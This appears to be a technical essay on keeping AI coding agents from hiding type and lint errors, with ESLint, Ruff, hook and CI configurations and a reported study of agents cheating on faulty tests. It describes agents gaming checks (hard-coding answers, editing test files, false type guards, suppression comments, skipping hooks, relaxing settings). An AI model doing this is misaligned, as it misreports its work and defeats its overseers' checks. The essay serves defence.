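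Many agent instruction files contain rules that a linter or formatter would already enforce, such as a maximum line length. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 popular projects that had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A small Gemini model flagged such rules in 62 files, and the first author confirmed 58 of them by hand. The study also found 42 files of 200 lines or more, the longest with 1,477, and 16 with contradictory instructions. It didn't test agents, so it doesn't show how much the extra rules hurt. A rule against `@ts-ignore` is redundant in this way only if the project's linter already bans the comment.

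The evidence that written rules fail is mostly anecdotal, like the CLAUDE.md post in which an agent quoted the rules it had just broken. AI Code Audit Taxonomy's *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient* collects more cases, including a project that told its agents never to silence errors without explanation but had 125 unexplained suppressions in its code. It ranks linters above documentation and documentation above nothing. Its cases can't establish that documentation is better than nothing, because they leave out projects whose rules worked and don't show how many violations there would have been without a rule.

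Written rules probably help. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Francesca Gomez found that agents cheated on faulty tests in 23.6% of runs. Adding one sentence against cheating cut this to 16.9%, and a separate policy document cut it to 9.7%.

### Rules about the suppressions themselves

A linter can report the suppressions as errors. This configuration for ESLint uses rules from typescript-eslint, the standard extension for TypeScript:

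```js
linterOptions: { reportUnusedDisableDirectives: "error" },
rules: {
  "@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any": "error",
  "@typescript-eslint/no-non-null-assertion": "error",
  "@typescript-eslint/ban-ts-comment": ["error", {
    "ts-ignore": true,
    "ts-nocheck": true,
    "ts-expect-error": "allow-with-description",
    minimumDescriptionLength: 20
  }]
}
```

The ESLint configuration forbids `any`, non-null assertions (`!`), `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-nocheck`. It accepts `@ts-expect-error` only with an explanation of at least 20 characters, and it reports any `eslint-disable` comment that no longer suppresses anything.

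Python tools have equivalents:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["PGH003", "PGH004", "RUF100", "ANN401"]

[tool.mypy]
warn_unused_ignores = true
enable_error_code = ["ignore-without-code"]
```

Astral's *blanket-noqa (PGH004)* describes a Ruff rule that reports `# noqa` comments that don't name a rule. Ruff's `PGH003` and mypy's `ignore-without-code` report `# type: ignore` comments that don't name an error code. Ruff also has `RUF100`, which finds unneeded `# noqa` comments, and `ANN401`, which reports most uses of `Any` in function signatures.

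These rules take minutes to set up in a new project, but in an old one they may produce hundreds of errors on the first day. Their main weakness is that they check how an exception is written, not whether it is justified. An agent can write the false explanation "TypeScript cannot infer this type correctly" above the discount subtraction, and the rule accepts it. An agent can also put an `eslint-disable` comment above an `any`, unless the project ignores such comments.

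In one Python project, comments almost completely defeated a rule that was switched on. Ruff's BLE001 reports code that catches every kind of error, which can stop a user from exiting the program, according to Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*. AI Code Audit Taxonomy's *Swallowed Exceptions* describes the project, pollypm, as having 1,066 places that catch every exception and then do nothing, 278 of them in a single user interface file. Almost all of them suppressed the rule with the comment `# noqa: BLE001`.

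The taxonomy, a catalogue of defects in AI-written Python, takes these figures from an issue in the project's repository and doesn't publish its detailed notes. It also doesn't establish whether an assistant or the developer added the comments. According to the taxonomy, catching every exception is sometimes right, for instance while a program is shutting down, but that is unlikely to explain 278 cases in one interface file.

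The comments at pollypm named the rule they silenced, and presumably each of them hid a real finding. A ban on bare comments would therefore have passed them all, and so would a check for unneeded ones. The linter would have to disregard the comments altogether:

```sh
ruff check --ignore-noqa src
eslint --no-inline-config src
```

Airbus' *Python* (2025) describes running Ruff with `noqa` comments ignored to check whether old ones were hiding errors. If the checks still pass, no comment is hiding an error, but unnecessary comments may remain, so it also describes searching the files for `noqa`. The Python type checker Pyright has a setting that makes it ignore `# type: ignore`. The TypeScript compiler has no such option for `@ts-ignore`, so a project needs a lint rule or a text search to find those comments.

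If the linter ignores every suppression comment, justified exceptions stop working too. The team then has to record them elsewhere, usually in the linter's settings, where an exception covers a whole file instead of one line.

### What happens when a ban closes one route

An agent that can't use `any` may use the next easiest workaround instead. OpenAI's *Prompting* gives Codex the sample goal of converting a JavaScript project to TypeScript so that it compiles in strict mode without explicit `any`. An agent could meet that goal by adding hundreds of casts.

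| Banned so far | What still clears the discount error | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `any` | `order.discount as number` | A lint rule against type assertions |
| Also assertions | `order.discount!` | `no-non-null-assertion` |
| Also non-null assertions | `type Order = Record<string, number>` | The compiler option `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` |
| Also unchecked lookups | A guard that always returns true | Someone who reads the guard |
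| Also false guards | `order.discount ?? 0` without finding out what a missing discount means | A test, if someone has decided what it should expect |

The guard in the fourth row looks like this:

```ts
function hasDiscount(order: Order): order is Order & { discount: number } {
  return true;
}
```

The return type means that any order for which the function returns true has a discount. TypeScript doesn't check this, so code that calls `hasDiscount` first can subtract the discount without a type error. OpenAI and Vaughan both rightly recommend guards over casts, but a false guard is harder to spot than a cast because it looks like careful code.

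An assistant can also avoid a type error by widening a type from a short list of allowed words to any string. No general rule can forbid this, since most strings in a program can be anything. Some projects allow casts only through a helper function that requires a written reason, which at least makes the reasons easy to search for.

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents substitute one escape hatch for another. Wynter's experiment suggests they don't always do so. When the checker reported deleted files, Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the defects instead of looking for a new shortcut. But it was able to fix those defects, and an agent that can't resolve a type error has more reason to look for another shortcut.

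### A record of old findings

ESLint can write a baseline, the list of old findings that a team tolerates, with `eslint --suppress-all`. The command creates a file like this:

```json
{
  "src/price.ts": {
    "@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any": { "count": 3 }
  }
}
```

If ESLint's suppressions file records three uses of `any` in `price.ts`, ESLint allows those three and fails on a fourth. It also fails if the number drops and nobody updates the file, so the limit goes down as uses are removed.

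For suppressions that no linter counts, a few lines in the build can do the same job:

```sh
count=$(grep -rE "@ts-ignore|@ts-expect-error|@ts-nocheck" src | wc -l)
test "$count" -le 41
```

The second line returns a nonzero exit code if the project contains more than 41 lines with such a comment.

In *test-infra*, developers at CleverThis proposed a check that fails the build when Python code catches every exception, unless a comment marks the case as justified. The code already contained about 337 cases, so CleverThis ran the check in report-only mode until someone could sort through them. In the meantime, new cases could also get in. Semgrep, the tool they used, could have protected new code from the first day by using an earlier commit as a baseline and failing only on new findings.

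A count can miss a new problem, because an agent can remove one harmless `any` from `price.ts` and add a dangerous one, leaving the total at three. Inline suppression comments lower the number of findings that ESLint reports, so a team that uses a baseline has reason to make ESLint ignore those comments. An agent can also regenerate the baseline, so the baseline file needs protection. No study covered here has tested baselines with coding agents.

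### Rejecting the edit and asking a person

A hook is a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in the work. In Claude Code, a hook can run before each edit and cancel it:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{ "type": "command", "command": "./no-suppressions.sh" }]
    }]
  }
}
```

```sh
#!/bin/sh
if jq -r '.tool_input | .new_string // .content // empty' |
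   grep -Eq '@ts-ignore|@ts-nocheck|eslint-disable'; then
  echo "Fix the error or report it. Don't suppress it." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

The script searches the text Claude is about to write for suppression comments. If it finds one, it exits with code 2, which cancels the edit and sends Claude the script's message. Unlike with a check at the end, the agent gets the message while the relevant code is still in its context. But the script also rejects edits that only repeat an old comment along with the lines around it. It misses changes the agent makes through shell commands, because the hook only watches two editing tools.

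thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* documents a check that requires a written justification and is aimed specifically at assistants. Every suppression comment needs a matching entry at the top of the file:

```python
"""
Purpose: Prices for the online shop

Suppressions:
    - operator: Orders without a discount never reach this function
"""

def final_price(order: Order) -> int:
    return 100 - order.discount  # type: ignore[operator]
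```

Without the entry, thailint reports the comment as unjustified, shows how to write the entry and warns that a human reviewer has to approve it. It also reports entries whose comment has been removed, and skipped tests without a reason. It can run as a pre-commit hook or in continuous integration, which is safer because an agent can skip the hook with `--no-verify`. The documentation's sample hook runs only when a commit changes a Python file, so a TypeScript project would have to adapt it.

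The tool doesn't check whether anybody approved the entry, and the agent has already been shown exactly what to write to pass the check. One entry also covers every suppression of the same rule in the file, so a single line about BLE001 would have been enough for all 278 comments in pollypm's interface file. By default thailint skips test files, and it doesn't look for `any`, casts or changes to the compiler's settings. Its documentation gives no figures on whether assistants suppress less when it is running.

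If a person spent two minutes reviewing each suppression, the 304 that CodeCureAgent made or attempted would take about ten hours. A team that gets that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them. Human approval therefore suits checks that are rarely wrong, since they need few exceptions.

### A way to report the problem

thailint's documentation suggests that an agent which can't resolve an error should ask permission before suppressing it. Gomez's experiment tested something close to this, with tests instead of static checks.

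She chose nine programming problems whose checkers rejected correct solutions or contained wrong data, so an agent with a valid answer could fail. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, giving 360 runs per condition. In four of the conditions, the agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, a policy document that named the forbidden shortcuts, both, or neither. In the fifth, they had only the extra sentence in their instructions.

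A run counted as cheating if the agent hard-coded expected answers or changed the test files. GPT-4o checked the submitted code for hard-coded answers, and a program compared the test files to detect changes.

| What the agents had | Runs with cheating | Answers written into the code | Test files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% | 50 | 35 |
| One sentence | 16.9% | – | – |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 32 | 22 |
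| Policy document | 9.7% | 12 | 23 |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 4 | 15 |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating completely, and the other two, both Gemini models, accounted for all the remaining cases. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5% against 50.6%), so they weren't simply giving up. They named the actual fault in 153 of their 154 reports.

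The agents' visible reasoning included a concern about the fault in 44.3% of all 1,800 runs, but their submitted solutions mentioned one in only 11.8%. The tool had little effect on some models until the policy specified what not to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither.

The last column is the most relevant to static checks, because changing a test file is more like adding `@ts-ignore` than copying an answer is. The policy reduced copying by about three quarters but reduced test file changes by only a third. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since 70 runs in the four main conditions changed a test file and still submitted a correct solution. Gomez counted them as cheating because her definition is based on the action itself.

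The experiment has other limitations. Gomez left out six models that cheated too rarely at the start, so the rates don't describe models in general. The nine problems differed widely. The tool's instructions also included a sentence saying that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the sentence.

Requiring a reason for each suppression gives the agent a similar alternative to disguising an error. It can write `@ts-expect-error` and explain that it couldn't find out what a missing discount means. In the experiment, however, filing a report didn't make a failing test pass, whereas a suppression with a reason does make the type checker pass, so an agent can finish by writing any reason the rule accepts. A closer equivalent would be for the agent to leave the error in place, let the build fail and explain the problem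 in its final message. OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex allows this by letting a session end with an explicit blocker and a specific question, though it also tells the model to persist until the task is done.

The agents in the experiment faced checks that were wrong, and they hardly cheated on nine comparison problems with correct checkers. The results therefore apply best to false positives. An agent that suppresses a correct type error to save effort might not use a reporting tool.

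### Settings and gates the agent can't change

None of these checks helps if the agent can switch it off. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS can name the people responsible for particular files:

```
/tsconfig.json              @shop/maintainers
/eslint.config.js           @shop/maintainers
/eslint-suppressions.json   @shop/maintainers
/package.json               @shop/maintainers
/.github/                   @shop/maintainers
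```

If the project's branch rules require it, GitHub won't merge a pull request that changes one of these files until a maintainer has approved it. The last entry covers the continuous integration instructions, and also covers the CODEOWNERS file if the team keeps it in that folder. GitHub normally runs the pull request's version of those instructions, so without that entry an agent could delete the type check in the same pull request that breaks the types.

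The build can also restore the approved settings before it runs the checks:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v4
  with:
    fetch-depth: 0
- run: npm ci
- run: git checkout origin/main -- tsconfig.json eslint.config.js
- run: npx tsc --noEmit
- run: npx eslint --no-inline-config src
```

The third command replaces both settings files with the versions from the main branch. An agent can still relax the settings and get a clean result on its own machine, but the server will report the errors. The build also calls the compiler directly instead of through the project's build command, so removing `tsc &&` from `package.json` has no effect on the check.

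This protection slows legitimate changes. A new library may need a new compiler option, which somebody other than the agent has to approve. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a developer working alone has nobody to approve theirs. And if the agent uses the account of an administrator who can bypass the rules, it may be able to bypass them too.

Protecting the settings doesn't stop agents from suppressing checks in the source code. In pollypm, comments silenced a rule that was still switched on, and a cast needs no change to any setting. Similarly, the agents in Wynter's study couldn't edit the rule files, yet they often deleted the new feature unless the checker reported deletions. For static checks, the equivalent would be a protected gate that also fails on every new suppression in the code, whether a comment, a cast or an `any`.
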